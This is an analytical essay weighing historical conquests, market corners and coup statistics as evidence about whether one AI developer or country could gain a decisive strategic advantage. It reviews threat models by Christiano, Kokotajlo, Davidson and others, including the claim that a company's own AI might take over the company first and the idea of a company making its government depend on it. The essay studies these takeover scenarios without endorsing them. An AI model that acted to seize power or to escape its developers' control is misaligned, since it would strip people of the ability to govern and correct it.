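Kokotajlo anticipated this objection to his argument about Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque. He thought that three such conquerors from one small region, within a few decades, could not be a coincidence. He had not heard of Albuquerque when he started writing, but predicted a third case from the other two and went looking for it. He also denied that these were a few successes among many failures, since Spain had beaten the two largest empires in the Americas and the Portuguese had no other region like the Indian Ocean to try to conquer.

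His successful prediction is some evidence that the first two conquests were not flukes, but a search for another success could not turn up failures. The point about size is stronger evidence, since anyone who chose the two largest American empires before looking at the results would have found two Spanish victories. Still, by a standard statistical method, two successes in two attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 16%. That calculation also assumes the attempts were independent, but Pizarro copied Cortés. The count itself depends on what counts as an attempt, because Pizarro had turned back from two earlier voyages.

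Other Spaniards with similar weapons failed against much smaller opponents.

### Narváez in Florida

Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast in 1520, left Spain on another expedition in 1527 with about 600 people. Charles V had licensed him to conquer and govern the coast from Florida to northern Mexico, so he had the legal backing that Cortés lacked. After desertions and a hurricane, about 400 people landed near Tampa Bay in April 1528. Narváez sent his ships ahead to look for a harbour and marched inland with about 300 men, and their crews never found him again.

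Narváez was heading for Apalachee, near modern Tallahassee, where he expected to find gold, but he found villages and maize fields. The Spaniards took a chief hostage, as Cortés and Pizarro had done, but this provoked attacks instead of obedience. They retreated to the coast, ate their horses, made nails out of their stirrups and spurs, and built five crude boats. About 250 men sailed west that September. Nearly all of them drowned, starved or died of disease, including Narváez, and only four reached Spanish Mexico, in 1536.

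Narváez made a terrible mistake by leaving his ships, but better leadership would probably not have given him an empire. Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro at Cajamarca, landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men. He kept his army together and seized one chief after another to get food and porters. He died beside the Mississippi in 1542, and about half of his men eventually reached Mexico with nothing to show for the expedition.

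Florida had no large state that collected tribute from millions of people, so capturing a ruler could give the Spaniards control of only a few villages, and they had no mass of resentful subjects to recruit. De Soto's failure counts against Kokotajlo's suggestion that experience was the unexplained part of the conquistadors' advantage, because few people had more relevant experience than De Soto.

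### The Mapuche

Pedro de Valdivia, another of Pizarro's officers, founded Santiago in central Chile in 1541 with about 150 Spaniards. From 1550 he built towns and forts further south, beyond the Biobío River, in the lands of the Mapuche, who lived in scattered communities and chose war leaders when they needed them. Inca armies had already failed to conquer them.

In December 1553 a Mapuche force killed Valdivia and about 50 other Spaniards at Tucapel. Its leader, Lautaro, had worked as Valdivia's groom and knew that horses tired, so he reportedly sent in his men one group after another. The Spaniards killed Lautaro in 1557 and rebuilt their towns, but his death did not oblige other Mapuche to surrender. The Mapuche learned to stop cavalry with long pikes and then built their own cavalry.

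In 1598 the Mapuche killed the governor of Chile, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, at Curalaba. In 1572 he had led the soldiers who caught Túpac Amaru, whose capture ended the last Inca state. By 1604 the Spaniards had lost all seven of their towns south of the Biobío, and in 1641 they accepted the river as a border. The Mapuche stayed independent until Chile and Argentina took their lands in the second half of the nineteenth century.

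The Spaniards had indigenous allies in Chile too, and epidemics also struck the Mapuche. But they had no central government for the Spaniards to capture, so the war lasted long enough for the Mapuche to acquire horses and learn how to fight mounted soldiers.

### William Walker in Nicaragua

William Walker, an American adventurer, came much closer to repeating what Pizarro had done. The Liberal side in Nicaragua's civil war hired him, and he landed in June 1855 with fewer than 60 men. In October he crossed Lake Nicaragua on a captured steamer and took Granada, the Conservative capital, while most of its defenders were elsewhere. Walker now had the city's leading families in his power, so the Conservative commander made peace. A few weeks later Walker had the commander shot, and he governed through a puppet president.

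In the summer of 1856 Walker made himself president of Nicaragua through a fraudulent election, and in September he legalised slavery. By then his puppet president and many of the Liberals had deserted him. The two Nicaraguan parties made peace with each other, and Costa Rica, Guatemala, El Salvador and Honduras sent troops against him.

Walker depended on recruits from the United States, who came on the steamships of a company that carried passengers across Nicaragua. He had seized the company's property and given it to rivals of Cornelius Vanderbilt, the shipping magnate who controlled the company. In December 1856 Vanderbilt's agents helped Costa Rican troops capture the river steamers, which cut Walker off from the Atlantic. He surrendered to an American naval officer in May 1857, after about a year and a half in power. He kept trying to return until a British captain caught him in 1860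 and handed him over to Honduras, which executed him.

Walker had local allies, hostages, a puppet ruler and a civil war to exploit. But his enemies united, and they could cut his supply line, whereas nobody in Mexico or Peru could stop ships from leaving Spain. His lead in weapons was also small, because the Central American armies had guns too.

We can't calculate a success rate from three failures alone, or from three successes alone. The failures do make Kokotajlo's denial hard to accept for conquistadors in general, although it holds for the two great empires. Capturing a ruler worked much better where he controlled a large, centralised state.

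### The Hunt brothers and silver

Bunker and Herbert Hunt, heirs to a Texas oil fortune, began buying silver in the early 1970s, when it cost about $2 an ounce and they thought it was underpriced. In the second half of 1979 they bought much more, partly through a company they shared with two Saudi investors. By the end of the year they and this company controlled about 195 million ounces. That was roughly 15% of the world's estimated stocks, according to *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), a report by staff of the SEC, the American stock-market regulator.

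About half of this was in futures contracts, which are agreements to buy silver later at a price fixed now. A buyer only has to put down a deposit, called margin. At the end of 1979, $30,000 controlled more than $170,000 worth of silver. The Hunts' contracts brought them about $97 million in cash when the price rose by a dollar an ounce, and they had to pay that much when it fell by a dollar.

| Date | Price per ounce |
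|---|---|
| End of July 1979 | About $9 |
| 31 December 1979 | $34.45 |
| 17 January 1980 | Peak of about $50 |
| 21 January | About $44 |
| 22 January | $34 |
| 10 March | $29.75 |
| 27 March | $10.80 |

The exchanges responded to the rise by demanding much larger deposits and limiting how many contracts a trader could hold. On 21 January Comex, the New York metals exchange, let traders only close the contracts they had, unless they were protecting a business that uses or sells silver against price changes. The Chicago exchange imposed similar restrictions the next day, and the price fell by about $10.

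The Hunts kept going by increasing their silver loans from about $520 million in mid-January to $1.4 billion in late March, when they ran out of cash and stopped paying their brokers. They survived with a new $1.1 billion loan, arranged partly through the family's oil company. The Los Angeles Times' *Hunt Brothers Accused of Manipulating Silver Futures in ’79 and ’80* puts the two brothers' losses at more than $1 billion.

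The new rules may not be the only cause of the fall in silver prices. The SEC notes that industrial users were already buying less and that high prices had led people to sell silver they owned. The Hunts and others accused the exchanges' governors of acting out of self-interest, since some governors or their employers had bet on lower prices. The futures regulator, the CFTC, found no proof of this.

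It is also debatable whether the Hunts were trying to control the market. A jury found in 1988 that they had manipulated it, but Webb (1996), in *Manipulation on Trial*, suggests that a jury of economists who believe markets are efficient might have disagreed. Webb was reviewing an account by Jeffrey Williams, an economist who had testified for the defence.

Whatever the Hunts intended, they never controlled the supply of silver as the Dutch had controlled nutmeg. Other people held about 85% of the world's silver and could sell whenever the price was high enough. The Hunts also depended on exchanges that could change the rules in a day, whereas the lawsuits against Standard Oil and Alcoa took years. In 1981 the CFTC required exchanges to set position limits for all futures contracts, which made another attempt on this scale harder.

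### Counting coups

Coups are the most thoroughly counted attempts to seize power. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup as an illegal, open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the head of the government, and counts it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet plotters who detained Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 therefore failed.

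Powell and Thyne combined 14 earlier datasets, checked doubtful events against news reports and searched for missing ones. They found 457 coup attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

| Region | Attempts | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 51.5% |
| Americas | 145 | 48.3% |
| Middle East | 72 | 45.8% |
| Asia | 59 | 55.9% |
| Europe | 12 | 33.3% |

The rate has stayed near half as the dataset has grown. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* gives a later total of 491 attempts, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival* counts 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024. Powell and Thyne last updated their data on 29 August 2026 to add an attempt in Niger that day. They warned that substantial revisions would follow.

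They leave out plots and rumours, because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. This is sensible, but it raises the measured success rate, because plots that the police break up in advance aren't counted. If there were one such plot for every open attempt, counting them would lower the rate from about 50% to 25%. The Cline Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois, includes thwarted conspiracies in its coup data.

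Plotters also choose when to act. As *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* points out, failure can mean prison, exile or death, so people are unlikely to try without some assurance of success. A success rate of one in two therefore describes officers who thought they had a good chance, and would be much too high for a group of officers picked at random.

### Why the expected winner wins

The political scientist Naunihal Singh wanted to explain why about half of coups fail. For *Seizing Power* (2014), he compiled a list of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and spent 300 hours interviewing people who had taken part in coups. He compares a coup to a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. He rejects the idea that it is like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins.

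Suppose a hundred colonels each want only to end up on the winning side. If they all think a coup has a 45% chance of succeeding, they stay loyal and it fails. If a radio broadcast raises their estimate to 55%, they all join and it succeeds, although nobody's weapons or political opinions have changed.

This is why plotters hurry to capture broadcasting stations. Singh calls their main task "making a fact", which Australian Outlook describes as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides. A broadcast works better than private messages because each officer knows that the others have heard it too. Governments can use the same method. In February 1981, rebels took the Spanish parliament hostage, but their coup collapsed within hours of King Juan Carlos appearing on television in uniform and ordering the army to support the constitution.

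Singh found that coups by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. His theory can explain this, because generals can more easily persuade other officers that the coup will succeed. But generals also command more troops, so the finding also fits the view of coups as battles. The theory is most convincing for coups with little fighting, in which most units wait to see who is ahead.

### After the first week

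A government can pass Powell and Thyne's seven-day test and still fall far short of lasting 25 years. Soldiers who joined a coup because they expected it to win may desert its leader when they expect someone else to win. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports Singh's finding that armies are more likely to attempt a coup if they have already carried out a successful one.

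General Abdourahamane Tchiani took power in Niger in a coup in July 2023, and some of his own soldiers tried to remove him three years later. He survived with the help of Russian troops, according to the Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Niger Coup*. *Niger Coup* concludes that divisions in the army are now a greater danger to him than civilian opposition.

The political scientist Barbara Geddes estimated in 1999 that military regimes had lasted about nine years on average, compared with about 15 for personal dictatorships and 23 for single-party regimes. Governments that begin with a coup can become any of these, and how long they last varies widely. Syria had eight successful coups between 1950 and 1970. None of the first seven kept its leaders in power for ten years, but Hafez al-Assad led the eighth, and he and his son ruled for a total of 54 years.

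If a government has the same chance of falling every year and lasts nine years on average, its chance of reaching 25 years is about 6%. With an average of 15 years, it is about 19%. Half of open coup attempts succeed, so a rough estimate is that 3% to 9% of them would lead to 25 years of control. The real figure could be higher, because Geddes's averages leave out regimes that had not yet ended, and a ruler who survives the first few years may become safer.

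Even a good estimate of how often coups fail would be of little use for conquest or new technology. Coup leaders take over an army, a tax system and a country that somebody else already controls, so they do not have to build a lead over everyone in it first.

### What nobody has counted

No comparable list exists for attempts by small forces to conquer large states. To make one, historians would have to decide what counts as a small force and a large state, and whether to include raids and voyages of exploration. The studies of how often one state dominated its neighbours can't replace such a list because they count decades rather than attempts. Business records are better, which allowed Golder and Tellis to count the pioneering firms that had failed.

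Any list of conquests probably makes success look too likely, because failures are more likely to be missing from the record. Most of what we know about Narváez's march comes from the accounts of the four men who survived it. If they had died too, we would know little more than that 300 people walked into Florida and disappeared.

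## What the cases can tell us about AI

We can't use history to estimate how likely one AI developer is to take over the world, because so many failed attempts are missing from the record. We can still use it to test some of the reasons people give for thinking that a takeover would be easy or hard. Most of these concern how far ahead a developer could get and how quickly its rivals would catch up.

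### How big a jump a small group would need

In his 2014 guest note to Grace's post, Christiano argued that anyone who expects AI to give a small group a decisive advantage has to explain why AI is unusual. Even with better technology, a small group normally does research more slowly than everyone else combined, so the others overtake it. It also tends to sell or lease its technology, which is worth more when more people use it. In a war, it may not want to arm its enemies, but Christiano expected allies to share technology until at most a handful of factions remained.

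He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That would make it equivalent to a team with a $10 trillion budget, when the world economy produced about $80 trillion a year. A 1,000-fold increase would still have left its effective budget smaller than that of the world's armed forces. He thought a 10,000-fold increase was conceivable but unlikely.

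The size of the jump depends on where the group starts. A company that spends $100 billion a year needs only a 100-fold jump to reach the same $10 trillion. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, each planned to spend more than $100 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres. The required jump has therefore become much smaller since 2014, although the leading companies' main rivals have grown too.

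The commenter Diego Caleiro objected that a project wouldn't have to match the world's output if it could steal what others produced. Christiano replied that it would then have to be better at theft than everyone else, and that AI looked more useful for production than for war. He thought a more realistic possibility was that some resource would suddenly become far more valuable. If the capacity to do AI research went from a small part of the economy to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%, though others would have time to buy in if the change happened slowly.

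Cortés and the Medici owned far less than half of the resources in their domains, but gained control because they could direct other people's. Christiano's figure is a better guide to the difficulty of beating everyone than to the difficulty of dividing them.

### Whether faster progress helps the leader

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if AI developed gradually. Christiano had said that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times that speed, a lead of four months to three years would be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

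Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up by nearly as much, since the same kinds of people and institutions would be involved. Britain failed to keep its early industrial machinery secret, but foreigners had decades to steal it and a whole economy to steal it from. An AI company would need to keep its secrets for only a few years. He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage in such a world at 30% or more.

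The claim about 30-year leads is doubtful. At 2% growth, such a lead makes a country less than twice as productive, so to be decisive, its weapons would have to be much further ahead than its economy. The country would also need enough of the new weapons, since *Dreadnought* alone could not have beaten the German fleet.

Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If researchers everywhere discover ten ideas a year and the leader has ten that nobody else has, the leader is a year ahead. If everyone then works ten times as fast, the others need only about five weeks to find ten ideas, and the leader would need 100 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

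Faster progress therefore shortens both the lead a project needs and the lead it has by the same factor, so it doesn't make the leader stronger relative to its rivals.

A project that made all its discoveries itself could avoid this. Kokotajlo compares two such projects to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the time gap shrinks. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start would probably gain a decisive advantage.

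By the end the two disagreed less than it had seemed. Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He doubted that a company could do it. Kokotajlo answered that he was imagining a company that gained control of the US government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks, rather than by going to war with it, and that the company's own AI would probably have taken over the company first. This is closer to what the Medici did than to what Kitchener did at Omdurman. But the Medici spent decades building their position, and foreign armies could still remove them.

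### Selling or hoarding

Christiano also objected that a project that keeps its technology to itself has less revenue, so it can buy fewer chips and less of other people's technology. Its competitors sell theirs, reinvest the money and overtake the project. He thought this would happen to any project that was not already a large part of the world economy.

Kokotajlo replied that investors or a parent company could support a project for several years, as Google was doing with its AI laboratory DeepMind. That would be harder if the economy were growing very fast, because a company that was rich at the start might be relatively poor three years later. A government would have less trouble, since it could tax the whole growing economy to pay for a secret project.

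Another commenter suggested that a company could sell the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. AI developers now usually do this by having customers send questions to a model on the company's computers. Customers never receive the model, so the developer can earn money and keep many of its secrets.

A leading AI company can't keep all of its advantages, because rivals can train their own models on its models' answers. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it had longer to think, which made similar models much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model about four months later.

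The AI leads that outsiders can measure are short compared with the 34 months Germany needed to match *Dreadnought*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2025 that open models, which anyone can download, took about three months on average to match the best closed ones. In early 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The best American companies are even closer to each other. Within four weeks in November and December 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that led on some major tests, and the leader has changed repeatedly since.

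These figures could understate the real leads, because a company may have a better model that it hasn't released. Test scores also don't show who has the most chips or customers.

In 2026 some developers began to restrict access to their strongest products. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, only to selected organisations. OpenAI also limited its strongest cyber capabilities to selected users. This is a step towards hoarding, because most rivals can't buy the best tools. But both companies kept selling other models, and anyone could learn from their announcements what was possible. So far this looks more like a controlled sale than the secret project that Kokotajlo had in mind.

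### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson considers how a country could gain a decisive advantage without fighting. If all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. But if AI and robots can do all mental and physical work, a country can spend its output on more of them, which then produce more output. Its growth rate would keep rising as its economy got bigger.

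Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. Differentiating it shows that the growth rate is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose two economies that don't trade begin with 60% and 40% of world output, and the larger one grows by 6% a year at first.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
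|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula makes the larger economy infinite soon afterwards, so actual growth would have to slow before then. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

If the smaller countries trade with one another, they grow as a single economy, so the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter, though together with its allies it already has more than half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a comparable gain would take the United States to about 70%.

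The leader would also have to do without some foreign goods. No country can make advanced chips alone, and if the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about lithography. Davidson thinks a leader might accept such a loss if its economy was doubling every year or faster, because it would soon recover. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

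He finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Countries that are behind can copy the leaders, which is why Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might show workers in an existing German factory how to build better robots, and then the robots and the know-how would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales.

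Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their current restrictions on AI chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also try. Such a lead could become permanent if the country then claimed most of the solar system's resources, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

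He thinks a single company could conceivably do this too, but it would need physical capital as well as clever software. If it had $1 trillion of factories and robots, and these doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. He first estimated that doubling would take about a year, but later decided that faster doubling was more plausible because the company's AI would by then be well beyond human ability.

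Davidson deliberately leaves out military responses, which is a large omission. Hui's account of Qin suggests that rivals may be slow to notice a rising power, but a country heading for 98% of world output would be hard to overlook.

### When a lead feeds itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in AI would grow rather than fade. He says a leader has a decisive economic advantage when its lead keeps reinforcing itself and no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time. This advantage is in wealth and doesn't necessarily let the leader force others to obey.

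His model compares a leader and a follower. Let x be the gap in the quality of their AI and z the gap in how widely they use it. With plenty of hardware, and after any initial head start has faded, the gaps change according to

dx/dt = βz − ax and dz/dt = ρx − cz.

Here a and c are the rates at which the follower catches up. The number β measures how much wider use improves the AI, for example by providing data, and ρ measures how much better AI encourages wider use. When a and c are positive, the gaps grow if

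βρ > ac.

Suppose a and c are both 0.2, so ac is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than ac, and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is more than ac, and the leader pulls away. If better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh copying, a becomes negative and the gap grows in any case.

A chip shortage slows the leader, but it can also protect its lead. A leader that spends its extra income on hardware can keep expanding when the follower can't afford to. The East India Company similarly used taxes from Bengal to pay for armies that its rivals couldn't match.

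Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with random values. The gaps closed in about a fifth of the runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. Self-improving AI was present in 96% of these extreme cases.

These percentages are not probabilities, and Sytsma doesn't present them as a forecast. Nobody has measured β or ρ, so he let each take any value from zero to one. About three-quarters of randomly chosen pairs of β and ρ make the gaps grow even if a and c are 0.25, the fastest rates of catching up in his illustrative scenarios. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that the rate of catching up stays the same however far behind the follower is. If followers tried harder as they fell further behind, the gap would eventually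 stop growing, though it might still be very large.

His results on timing are more useful. He let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own, by slowing the leader's research and hardware purchases. Medium-strength measures prevented the 100-fold gap in 68% of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6% with it. Earlier action usually worked better. Likewise, alliances among Qin's neighbours had a much better chance before Qin held half of the land.

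### The Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead in AI would quickly become a military one. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, he compares that military lead to the one an American-led coalition had in the 1991 Gulf War, when it drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, about as many troops and tanks as the coalition, and months to prepare its defences. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

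Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided weapons, sensors and night sights. He expects superintelligent AI to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would be just as decisive. He even thinks an actor with that lead could find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

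The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that technology alone can't explain the coalition's low losses. Some US Marines fought in much older tanks without modern night sights and also suffered very few losses. Iraqi troops made serious mistakes. They piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, which gave away their positions and didn't stop shells, and they often failed to post lookouts. In Biddle's view, the coalition's better technology let its well-trained crews exploit these mistakes on a huge scale. In computer simulations of one tank battle, American losses were much higher when the Iraqis avoided their errors, or when the Americans lacked their best equipment.

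If Biddle is right, the same lead would have been worth much less against a skilful army. Omdurman fits his account, since the Mahdists' charge across open ground made Kitchener's guns far more effective. An AI that planned operations well could supply skill as well as weapons.

Winning the battle also didn't give the coalition control of Iraq. It didn't try to occupy the country, and Saddam Hussein ruled for another 12 years. When the United States invaded in 2003, it took Baghdad in three weeks and then fought an insurgency for years. The Gulf War can't support Aschenbrenner's claim about nuclear weapons, because Iraq had none.

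### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if one country raced towards a decisive advantage, its rivals would spy on its AI projects, then damage them with cyberattacks, and if necessary bomb its power stations or data centres. Since every major power could do this to the others, none could safely try to take over. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war.

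Sabotage avoids one of the main problems that cause balancing to fail. The states around Qin had to fight together, but each preferred to leave the fighting to the others. One country with good hackers can damage a data centre without an alliance.

But the saboteur has to know when to act. If progress is gradual, no particular month looks like the last chance, and if it is sudden, the leader may finish before anyone notices. Bombing data centres in a country with nuclear weapons could also start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

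A commenter in Grace's group suggested Israel's 1981 air raid on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a model for stopping a dangerous project. The raid destroyed the reactor, but Iraq then began a larger and more secret programme. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project and used them to copy the bomb rather than sabotage it. An AI project's rivals might also choose theft over sabotage, since they would gain more from having the model than from damaging it.

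### Copies, chips and governments

AI is much easier to steal than any of the weapons in the historical cases. A trained model is a computer file, so a thief with enough chips could start using it almost at once, whereas Soviet scientists still had to build reactors after Fuchs had described the bomb. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that American AI companies had such poor security that China could easily steal their best ideas, and perhaps the models themselves.

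Bostrom thought a rival that could watch the leader closely might still need months to change its approach. One member of Grace's group asked why the rival couldn't just run the leader's code. Another answered that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was worse, and that the code might not suit the rival's computers.

Easy copying could also help the leader. Cortés and Pizarro needed allies and a steady supply of settlers, and Hongi Hika had no officials to govern the people he defeated. A developer could run as many copies of a capable AI as its chips allowed, and use them as engineers, administrators or military commanders. If the copies reliably did what the developer wanted, it would not have to worry about an officer changing sides, as Kaʻiana did before the battle for Oʻahu.

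Self-improvement could be the most important difference between AI and the historical cases. Qin and the East India Company used each conquest to pay for the next, but this took several generations, during which their rivals could have reformed. AI that does AI research might produce a similar effect in months. Even Christiano agreed that a very fast jump in ability could give its owner a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the rest of the world.

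A developer still needs chips and electricity, and it can't make either by writing better software. The Pacific chiefs were similarly dependent, because they could fire muskets but not make them. ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so governments can cut off a developer's chip supply more easily than anyone could have cut off the gun trade in New Zealand. Electricity, however, may favour China. Aschenbrenner expected the largest AI projects to need 100 gigawatts, and noted that China had added roughly as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total.

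Finally, every AI company operates under a government that could tax it, break it up or take it over. If a government took over the leading company, the lead would pass to a state that already had an army and millions of taxpayers. Davidson thinks a company might try to prevent this by lobbying, fighting in court and making the government depend on its services. The East India Company governed most of India, and Parliament still abolished its rule with one act. But Parliament and the British army did not depend on the Company to function. A government that relied on one company's AI to run its legislature and command its army might find it much harder to act against that company.
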